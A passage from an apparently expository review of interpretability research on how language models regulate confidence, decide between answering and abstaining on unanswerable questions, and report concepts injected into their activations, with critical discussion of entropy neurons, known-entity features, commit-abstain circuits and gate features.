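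Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, found a similar connection when models answer questions about a supplied text. They ablated the five strongest induction heads on questions that the models had answered correctly and on which these heads were active. This made entropy neurons less active, while ablating random heads made almost no difference. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, but ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

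Removing the induction heads nevertheless raised the models' overall entropy. These heads make a model more confident by promoting the copied word, and the entropy neurons they excite undo only part of that increase in confidence. As a result, a correct answer copied from the text can look more uncertain than it should. Kuleshova and colleagues correct for this by multiplying entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. For Llama-2-13B on one set of questions, this correction improved the detection of unsupported answers from 0.62 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the activity of induction heads predicts correct answers by itself.

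### Context against stored knowledge

If entropy neurons counteract copying, they might affect whether a model believes its prompt or its training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from context ("Italy"), from stored knowledge ("France") or with something else. The researchers replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages and counted how many answers changed category. The figures in brackets are averages for 100 random sets of neurons:

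| Model | All answers that changed | From something else to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The evidence that entropy neurons settle conflicts between context and stored knowledge is weak, and the effects are small. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that these neurons inhibit copying from context. In four of the five models, ablating them made the model copy more often when its original answer had matched neither source. But only Mistral-7B clearly switched from stored knowledge to context more often than when random neurons were ablated, and three models switched less often.

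It is also surprising that any answers changed. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, and scaling all the logits down by the same factor can't change which one that is. If "Italy" has a logit of 5 and "France" has 4, multiplying both by 0.6 gives 3 and 2.4. LayerNorm's constant vector could occasionally change the top token when two logits are close, but Llama's version of normalisation has no such constant. The changes in Llama must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens. The neurons the researchers selected in Llama also lack the large weights typical of entropy neurons.

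The size of the effect depends strongly on the replacement value. In GPT-2 small, replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value rather than its average changed 93.8% of answers. Scaling alone could not change the answers, so these neurons can have large direct effects when an experiment moves their activations far enough from the average.

### Other ways to adjust confidence

Entropy neurons are one of several mechanisms that affect confidence. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. One in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence by moving its predictions closer to overall word frequencies. It does this by suppressing common words, which the model otherwise predicts more often than their frequency justifies. Unlike entropy neurons, it favours some words over others.

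Confidence also changes before the last layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer of Phi-2 as the model answered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy levelled off at layer 26, while calibration error rose until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers. Those layers therefore adjusted the model's confidence with little change in its accuracy.

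Language models also become more or less confident when developers train them further to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. It concludes that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the same neurons could be more active after training.

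### Is scaling every logit a form of gating?

An entropy neuron gates the logits under the definition used here. Suppose that two words are tied without a signal, and that the signal puts one of them 5 points ahead when the neuron is inactive. If the active neuron multiplies all logits by 0.6, the lead is only 3 when it is active, so the interaction is 3 − 5 − 0 + 0 = −2. The interaction is zero if we measure only which word comes first, because the signal has the same effect on that in both states. A subtractive inhibitor can have zero interaction when we measure the lead but a nonzero one when we measure which word comes first.

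The scaling still matters when a model picks words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. In the example above, the chance of choosing the top word ten times in a row falls from 43% to 9%.

A repeated phrase may activate an entropy neuron, which then weakens the copied word and all its competitors by the same factor. The neuron is therefore better called a gain control than a gate on any particular representation. To show that it gates copying specifically, researchers would have to find that it reduces the effect of copying more than the effect of other equally strong signals.

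A model's confidence can fall without the model expressing doubt. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes between adjusting output probabilities, which entropy neurons do, and computing the confidence that a model states in words. For example, a model could give "France" a probability of only 40% and still answer "France" without hedging.

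## Answering or admitting ignorance

When a model admits that it doesn't know something, that admission competes with the answer it would otherwise give. Two influential studies traced this competition to features that recognise familiar names, and a more recent study looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that determine which output the model gives.

### Features for known and unknown entities

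Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of entity. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

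To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers steered the model by adding a feature's vector to the residual stream. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Refusals also fell sharply when the researchers edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. They had found both features in the base model, so chatbot training seems to have reused an existing signal.

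The unknown-entity feature also disrupts recall by acting as a blocking gate on stored facts. Some heads in later layers attend to a name and copy facts about it to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity feature increased it.

However, the vectors that changed refusals were about twice as long as the residual stream itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the test with values that the feature takes on ordinary questions. They copied its value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one, and calculated

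strength = (change in refusal rate after copying) / (natural difference in refusal rate).

A strength of 1 would mean the feature alone accounts for the difference, but they found only a small fraction of that. Refusals became common only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. A separate direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values, so the test can detect such an effect. The unknown-entity feature can cause refusals, but it doesn't seem to be what usually causes them.

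Che and Li also tested the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities, which captures more than a single feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this difference had a strong effect on refusals and removing it had a weak one, as in an OR circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had the stronger effect, as in an AND circuit, so even this fairly simple signal may work differently in the two models.

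### A default refusal that familiar names inhibit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. To find out why, the researchers built a replacement model out of interpretable features, traced how the features activated or inhibited one another, and tested the resulting hypotheses on the original model.

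A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a human and an assistant activate this group, so refusing is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. Other features push the model to name a sport, but not strongly enough. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

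Known-entity features let the model answer through disinhibition. Suppose the sports features give "Basketball" a logit of 4 and the "can't answer" features give the apology a logit of 6, so the model apologises. If known-entity features lower the apology's logit by 5, to 1, the model answers "Basketball", whose logit is still 4. In this simple version, the "can't answer" features gate whether the model says "Basketball" without changing that answer's logit.

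The interventions mostly support this account:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
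| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Inhibit "known answer" | Eventually refuses |

The last question shows how a misfire can lead the model to invent an answer. Without any intervention, the model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't know the answer. With the refusal suppressed, the model guessed a plausible paper from Karpathy's field.

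The third row does not fit the account, because an unfamiliar name should promote refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and they conclude they have found only part of the mechanism. The need for large changes is a serious limitation, because Che and Li's results for Gemma show that a feature can have a strong effect at an artificial value and little effect at a natural one. The examples are also selected, because the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

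### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

A broader study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no known answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the accompanying passage, and those in MuSiQue lack a document needed to work out the answer.

The researchers made a list A of 17 tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I". Every other token belongs to C, for commitment. Before the model generates anything, they compute the margin

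Δ = (highest logit in C) − (highest logit in A).

If "The" has a logit of 12 and "Unfortunately" has 9, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

They then use direct logit attribution to split the margin into contributions from individual components:

Δ = κ + Σ vₖ, with vₖ = (u_c − u_a)·cₖ.

Here cₖ is the output of head or MLP block k, u_c and u_a are the unembedding columns of the two top tokens, and κ collects the remaining terms.

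The margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Its mean AUROC was 0.811, so a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, an error Nguyen and colleagues call "unsupported commitment". The rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The opposite error was about as common. Averaging their results for the ten models shows that the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of answerable questions. The models' main problem is therefore poor separation rather than a general bias towards answering.

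To find the components responsible, the researchers adapted Causal Head Gating. They learned coefficients for MLP blocks as well as attention heads, and replaced the original objective with

L = −average of (2y − 1)Δ,

where y is 1 for answerable questions and 0 for unanswerable ones. Minimising L raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. After the method's usual two fits, they called a component "commitment-promoting" if it stayed on despite pressure to remove it, and "abstention-promoting" if it stayed off despite pressure to keep it. A component had to get the same label in at least eight of ten runs.

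The resulting circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the components in the circuit were MLP blocks. The researchers searched only about 80 candidates per model, chosen by their direct contributions, so the search could have missed components that act through others. However, quadrupling the number of candidates in three models added at most two components of either type.

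Abstention signals also arrived later than commitment signals. When the researchers added up contributions layer by layer, the total rose towards answering over the first 80% of the network, whether the model correctly abstained or wrongly answered. The total then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered wrongly, the total kept rising until 90% of the way through, then dropped too. Commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in the earlier layers of all ten models, though not always by much. The two groups' average positions differed by 13% to 14% of the network's depth in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

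One example is a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. In Llama 3.2 3B, the MLP block in layer 19 added 8.27 to the margin, while those in layers 21 and 27 subtracted 2.29 and 2.73. The final margin was still 7.94, and the model answered "Yes, data sharing and patient engagement can improve MS monitoring." This reply seems sensible, so some of the errors may come from the dataset's labels rather than the model.

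Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment builds up early and that later abstention signals are too weak to correct it.

### What happens when the components are removed

If the two groups of components were simple opposites, removing one would make models answer more and removing the other would make them abstain more. In fact, removing either group mostly moved decisions from abstaining to answering:

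| Components removed | From abstaining to answering | From answering to abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

The percentages are shares of all test questions, averaged over the ten models.

The labels are misleading because they do not depend on whether a component pushes towards answering or abstaining. They depend on whether its contribution to the margin is higher on answerable or unanswerable questions. The first component below is an example from the paper, and the second follows from the same rule:

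| Contribution when answerable | Contribution when unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| −0.5 | −3.0 | +2.5 | Commitment-promoting |

Both components push hardest when the question has no answer, but the first always pushes towards answering and the second towards abstaining. The second does what a useful correction would do, yet the procedure labels it commitment-promoting. Removing many components like the second would make a model answer more often, which is what happened.

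The commitment-promoting group would be better called "facilitating", the term in the original gating method, because these components help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. This explains why removing them reduced AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for random sets of the same size. In Qwen 3.5 4B, AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

The result for the abstention-promoting group depends heavily on two models. Removing these components moved 52.9% of decisions towards answering in Llama 3.2 3B and 44.8% in Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2% moved towards answering and 9.5% towards abstaining, so there was no overall direction. By contrast, removing the commitment-promoting group moved more decisions towards answering in nine of the ten models.

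The locations of the "abstention-promoting" components are therefore weak evidence for a late correction. The layer-by-layer totals are better evidence, because they use the actual sign of each contribution.

### What happens when the components are amplified

Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by a factor α. At α = 3, the two groups did behave as their names suggest:

| Components amplified | Answerable questions on which the model abstained | Unanswerable questions that it answered |
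|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Amplifying the commitment-promoting group made models answer more of the unanswerable questions, but so did removing it. Wrongful abstentions made up only about 16% of all test questions, so they can't account for all of the 31.7% that moved towards answering. If a component simply added a fixed amount v to the margin, tripling its output would add 2v and removing it would subtract v, so the two changes would have opposite effects. Either the components also influence the margin through later layers, or removing them damages the model. General damage would probably favour answering, because a model abstains only when the highest-scoring of 17 abstaining tokens beats the highest-scoring of all the others.

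Amplifying the commitment-promoting components 100 times or more almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones as much raised wrongful answers back to about 26%. When a component's output is enormous, the next layer's input after normalisation contains little besides that component's direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment-promoting components carry a strong signal of their own, while abstention-promoting ones can't guarantee abstention.

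A simpler explanation is that such extreme amplification breaks the model. A broken model might produce almost any token, and all but 17 tokens count as answers. In seven of the ten models, the rate of wrongful answers returned to within about half a percentage point of where it started, which fits this explanation well. The results for moderate amplification are more informative.

The circuit contains information about whether a question is answerable. The researchers trained a small neural network on the contributions of the circuit's components to decide when to abstain. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin and about 69% for a network trained on the same number of other components. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A linear classifier achieved most of the improvement, so adding the contributions with equal weight seems to lose information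 that different weights can recover. But this is a new readout and does not show how the original model decides.

### A default to inhibit or a correction that comes too late

In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model abstains by default and invents an answer when something wrongly inhibits abstention. In the account of the Commit-Abstain Circuit, a tendency to answer builds up first, and abstention fails to overturn it in later layers. Both accounts could be true of one model, because a default is what the model does without a particular signal, whichever layers produce it. A familiar name might inhibit the "can't answer" features in the middle layers, leaving only a weak push towards abstention in the last ones. The decomposition of the margin would show the weak push but not the inhibition that caused it.

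Models seem to differ in whether they answer or refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B about events before and after the end of its training data. It refused 147 questions, all about later events, and none of the 156 questions about earlier events that it got wrong. Kazei found a feature for the opening words of a refusal but none that marked invented answers, and concludes that this model answers by default. On the later events, Qwen refused 37% of the questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5%. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast with made-up entities. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about them, while Gemma 2 2B invented answers to about 70%, although a probe could perfectly separate real entities from fake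 ones.

Kazei suggests that these defaults come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. For Llama 3, this training included examples of refusing questions that the model had confidently got wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways. Haiku itself provides better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues left out the conversation format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

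The task also matters, and the evidence here is stronger because it comes from the same models and the same method. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Llama 3.2 3B leaned towards answering 50.8% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 but only 7.4% of those in MuSiQue. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly leaned towards abstaining on 74.0% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue and 28.6% of those in KUQ. Describing either model as having a single default would therefore be misleading. Instructions can also change how willing a model is to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that telling models to use a different confidence threshold changed how often they abstained but left their internal confidence essentially unchanged.

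Recognising a name helps with a question about an obscure athlete, but it is less useful for a question about a passage, because the question can mention only familiar names and still have no answer in the passage. Models may still use a shared mechanism to abstain for different reasons. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed one direction from ambiguous questions and another from questions about fictional entities. In Qwen3-4B, steering with either direction also affected abstention on the other kind of question, and the effects were concentrated in the middle layers.

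Some of the disagreement probably comes from their different methods. Lindsey and colleagues followed chains of features on a few prompts, so they could see one feature inhibit another. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over many questions and measured whole heads and MLP blocks, each of which may contain features with opposite effects.

Both studies also focused on the first token of the response, which can be a poor guide to the full response once a researcher has intervened. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, 97% of its responses began with the words of a refusal, but only 30% ended up refusing, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, led to about the same share of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found the 97.6% agreement in models they had not altered, so their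 removal and amplification experiments may overstate how often the full response would change.

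## Reporting a concept injected into the model

In a concept injection experiment, researchers leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's activations directly, so they know which signal is present. They ask the model whether it has noticed anything. Models often answer "No", sometimes while the injected concept influences their wording, which makes these experiments useful for searching for a gate.

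### Detecting a change and naming it

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the experiment in 2025 with Claude models. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated it mostly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. To get a vector for "bread", they recorded the residual stream at the last token of a prompt asking about bread, and subtracted its average over prompts about 100 unrelated words. They then added the vector to the stream at layer 37:

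h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream, v is the concept vector and α is the strength, usually 4. The prompt explained that a researcher would inject "thoughts" on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and what the thought was about.

Naming an injected concept is less surprising than detecting the injection, because a "bread" vector in a late layer can directly raise the score of the word "bread". The vector has no such connection to the word "Yes", so detection requires further computation. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's response with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the concept.

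Across 500 concepts, the model detected 38.2% of injections on average and never reported one on trials without an injection. The detection rate ranged from 0% for "silk" to 100% for "garlic". When the researchers injected "mirrors", the model denied detecting a thought and then discussed the limits of self-perception. The lack of false reports depended partly on how the trials were numbered. The researchers used numbers from 1 to 10, and calling a trial number 30 reliably made the model report a thought about apples without any injection.

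Detection worked best when the researchers injected the vector in the middle layers, while naming kept improving with injections in later layers. The two abilities therefore seem to rely on mostly different components. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) also scores them separately, in models that process images. The model must also name the image's main object, so it does not get full credit if it says it sees the injected concept in the image.

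### Features that promote "No"

Macar and colleagues first looked for layers important to detection. When they replaced the output of the MLP block in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any block. They also copied each block's output from an injected run into a run without an injection, and only the layer 45 MLP clearly raised detection.

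To look inside the MLP blocks, they used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce a block's output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by direct logit attribution. The gate features are the 200 that most strongly promoted "No" over "Yes". In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate feature activates just before an emphatic "no".

The researchers then exchanged the gate features' activations between runs with and without an injection:

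| Run | Gate features' activations | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Unchanged | 39.5% |
| Injection | From a run without an injection | 10.1% |
| No injection | Unchanged | 0% |
| No injection | From a run with an injection | At most 25.1% |

The paper calls the change in the second row "ablation", but it switches the gates back on, because these features are most active without an injection. The drop to 10.1% is therefore what we would expect from a blocking gate.

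Switching the gates back on had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers started the response for the model, it still named the concept in 46.2% of cases, down from 57.7%, so information about the concept must reach the output by other routes. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no clear effect on detection, so the model seems to answer "Yes" mainly through disinhibition.

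It is less clear that these features gate another signal. An injection raises detection by 14.4 percentage points (from 25.1% to 39.5%) when the gate features are quiet and by 10.1 points when they are active. The two-by-two interaction is therefore only about −4 points. It would be larger if the 25.1%, which is a maximum, overstates the typical effect. Most of the injection's effect seems to pass through the gate features, and they do little to change the effect of the part that bypasses them. They also write directly towards "No", so they may just subtract from the lead of "Yes", which would gate only the final answer. Logits for all four combinations would help settle this.

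### Many weak signals and an inverted V

The gate features respond to the size of an injection more than to its direction. Their activation is highest at zero strength and falls as the strength becomes more positive or more negative, which gives an inverted V. A single feature that took the injected vector as direct input couldn't do this, because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and if adding the vector lowers that sum, subtracting the vector raises it.

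Two earlier features with opposite preferences can solve the problem. If s is the strength of the injection, a simple version is

gate = max(0, 5 − max(0, s) − max(0, −s)).

The gate is 5 when s = 0, and 1 when s is either 4 or −4.

Macar and colleagues found evidence carriers that suppress the gate features. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections. The evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and the gate features are in layers 45 to 61.

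To test the connection, the researchers returned the evidence carriers to their no-injection values while leaving the injection in place. The activation of the top gate feature roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Doing the same to features weakly connected to the gate barely changed the gate's activation. Resetting the carriers also raised the gate's activation for "monuments", a concept the model never detected, so in such cases the carriers seem to suppress the gate, but not enough.

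No small group of carriers is essential. Resetting 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, about the same drop as resetting fewer than 200 gate features. Copying all of their activations into runs without an injection raised detection only to about 10.5%. Resetting so many features also removes much of the injection's effect on the later MLP blocks, so the drop in detection is weak evidence for this mechanism, and the effect on the gate feature is more convincing. Resetting the carriers also lowered naming from 57.7% to 38.3%, so they carry information about which concept is present.

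### The role of preference training

Gemma's base model, which has had no chatbot training, reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. It often answered "Yes", but no more often when a thought had been injected.

Macar and colleagues looked for the stage of training that changes this in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses, did not help. The improvement came with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The researchers then trained the supervised model on 5,000 such pairs in several ways:

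| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

Exposure to good responses therefore isn't enough, and the comparison with worse ones matters. The subject of the responses seems to matter less, since training on a single subject, such as code or mathematics, gave scores between +3.8 and +14.9 points.

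It is less certain that preference training creates the gate features, because the training experiments mostly used OLMo, while the feature analysis used Gemma. The inverted V is much weaker in Gemma's base model, but the researchers measured it with transcoders trained on the chat model, and these transcoders may fit the base model less well. When they applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best score was only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the released chat model, so other parts of Gemma's training must also contribute.

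Chatbot training also seems to suppress some correct reports. At a strength of 2, removing a direction involved in refusing harmful requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The gate features still showed their inverted-V pattern, so they aren't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

A single trained vector, added at layer 29 on every trial, did even better. It raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 points without any false positives, and the top gate feature became less important. But with the same vector, the model's rate of detecting that someone else had written part of its response fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. The vector therefore improved one kind of report without improving the model's self-knowledge in general.

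### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues test whether the model can locate an injection as well as detect it. Their prompt lists ten words with labels such as 0 to 9, and the model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own earlier output as a clue.

They first searched each model's vocabulary for concepts that it could locate well and kept the best 300. The accuracy below is therefore for favourable concepts, averaged over six sets of labels:

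| Model | Correct position with an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

To find gate heads, they trained a mask to choose 32 attention heads whose outputs, exchanged together at the last token, would most affect whether the model reported a position. One mask looked for heads that turn reports on when their outputs from an injected run go into a clean run. Another looked for heads that turn reports off in the reverse exchange. Both worked on new trials:

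| Model | Position reports in a clean run, before and after | "None" in an injected run, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% → 41.8% | 37.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% → 69.3% | 25.3% → 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% → 62.6% | 23.8% → 80.7% |

The two masks share only 16 to 18 heads in each model, so "gate heads" refers to two overlapping sets. Several different sets of heads may be able to act as the gate.

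The router heads were easier to find. Replacing the output of one head at a time made almost no difference for most heads, but clearly reduced the model's accuracy for one head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma. These heads are in a single layer just after the gate heads. During an injection, they attend more to the token that follows the affected word. Forcing them to attend to the token after a different word made the model name that word's position in 63% of trials in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

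### Combining signals from two positions

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues started with a clean run and gave the two groups conflicting information. For example, the gate heads' outputs could come from a run with an injection at position 2, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at position 7. The reported position mostly followed the router heads:

| Model | Router's position | Gate's position | Each other position, on average | "None" |
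|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 39% |

In Llama, the gate's position was even less common than the other positions were on average, so the gate heads there seem to contribute no information about location.

This shows that the router heads select the position, but not that the gate heads control their effect. For that, we need to compare how often the model reports any position when each group's outputs come from a clean or an injected run:

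| Model | Both clean | Only router injected | Only gate injected | Both injected | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 14.1% | 36.2% | 50.3% | +10.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 73.7% | +0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 9.8% | 42.7% | 61.7% | +21.4 points |

The interaction is positive in Qwen and Gemma, as expected for an enabling gate, but in Llama the two effects add. The same calculation in runs that start with an injection gives smaller interactions of +4.5, −1.2 and +8.7 points. These figures use the rate of reports instead of logits, and the rates for clean runs come from only 180 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

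The positions that the models named are stronger evidence. When only the router heads' outputs came from an injected run, Qwen reported a position in 14.1% of trials and Gemma in 9.8%, so they named the router's position at most that often. When the gate heads' outputs also came from an injected run, with the injection at a different position, the models named the router's position in 38.0% and 40.1% of trials. The router heads' information therefore has much more effect when the gate heads are in their injected state. This argument doesn't work for Llama, which often reports a position when nothing has been injected.

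The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. An injection changes the keys that a head compares with its query. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger than for other concepts, but the query responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times more strongly. Removing the five largest components of the injected change from each gate head's output cut correct reports from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma. In Llama, correct reports fell only from 69.3% to 57.4%, so the gate heads seem less important in that model.

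### Why the two studies found different gates

The blocking gate features and the enabling gate heads could be two parts of one circuit. The heads might bring evidence of an injection to the last token, where that evidence suppresses the features that promote "No". Neither study measured both kinds of component in the same model to test this.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Zou and colleagues inject at a single word and read the answer at the end of the prompt, so attention heads have to carry the information between them. In the work by Macar and colleagues, features at the last token respond in the layer right after the injection. The vector therefore seems to be present at that token already, and an MLP block can respond to it without attention. Macar and colleagues also don't ask the model for a position, so a router head has nothing to select.

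The depth of the injection may matter too. The gate heads in Gemma 3 12B are 44% to 58% of the way through the network, but the injection in Gemma 3 27B is at 60%. If the larger model has similar heads at a similar depth, the injection comes too late to affect them. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because results from an injection at layer 29, 47% of the way through, also pointed to the MLP block in layer 45.

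The methods also differ. Macar and colleagues tested attention heads, and then whole attention layers, one at a time and found none that was critical. Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads together, spread over at least four layers. Their chosen sets clearly outperformed random ones only when the sets contained more than 16 heads. Testing heads or layers one at a time could easily miss such a group. Zou and colleagues did not study MLP blocks, so their results don't rule out the gate features either.

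Transcoders only approximate the original network, so their features may not match what the model computes. This is less of a concern for the interventions on the gate features, which change only those features' contributions and leave the rest of the model as it was. The tests that first identified layer 45 didn't use transcoders. The number of evidence carriers is more doubtful, because a transcoder could split one mechanism into many features.

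### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. The model appeared to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy, after they corrected for its usual preference for "No". They also made the same injections while asking control questions whose answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injection at layer 0 raised "Yes" relative to "No" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model's apparent detection therefore seems to be entirely a general push towards "Yes".

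This doesn't show that the same is true of larger models. According to Hahami and colleagues, Lindsey asked Claude similar control questions and still found evidence of detection. Macar and colleagues also argue that a single "yes" direction can't explain their results. If the difference between two concept vectors triggers a report because it points towards "yes", the opposite vector should not trigger one. But for 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both vectors triggered reports.

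That argument rules out a single direction that pushes the model toward "Yes", but injections in opposite directions could still both push it that way. The top gate feature responds to "no" in ordinary text, and injections in opposite directions both suppress it. Suppressing it might therefore make the model say "Yes" to unrelated questions too. Measuring the gate features during the control questions would test this directly.

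Asking where the injection is avoids the problem, because a push towards "Yes" doesn't favour any position. When Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, Llama was right up to 88% of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both results held only for injections in the early layers, and accuracy fell to chance by about layer 10.

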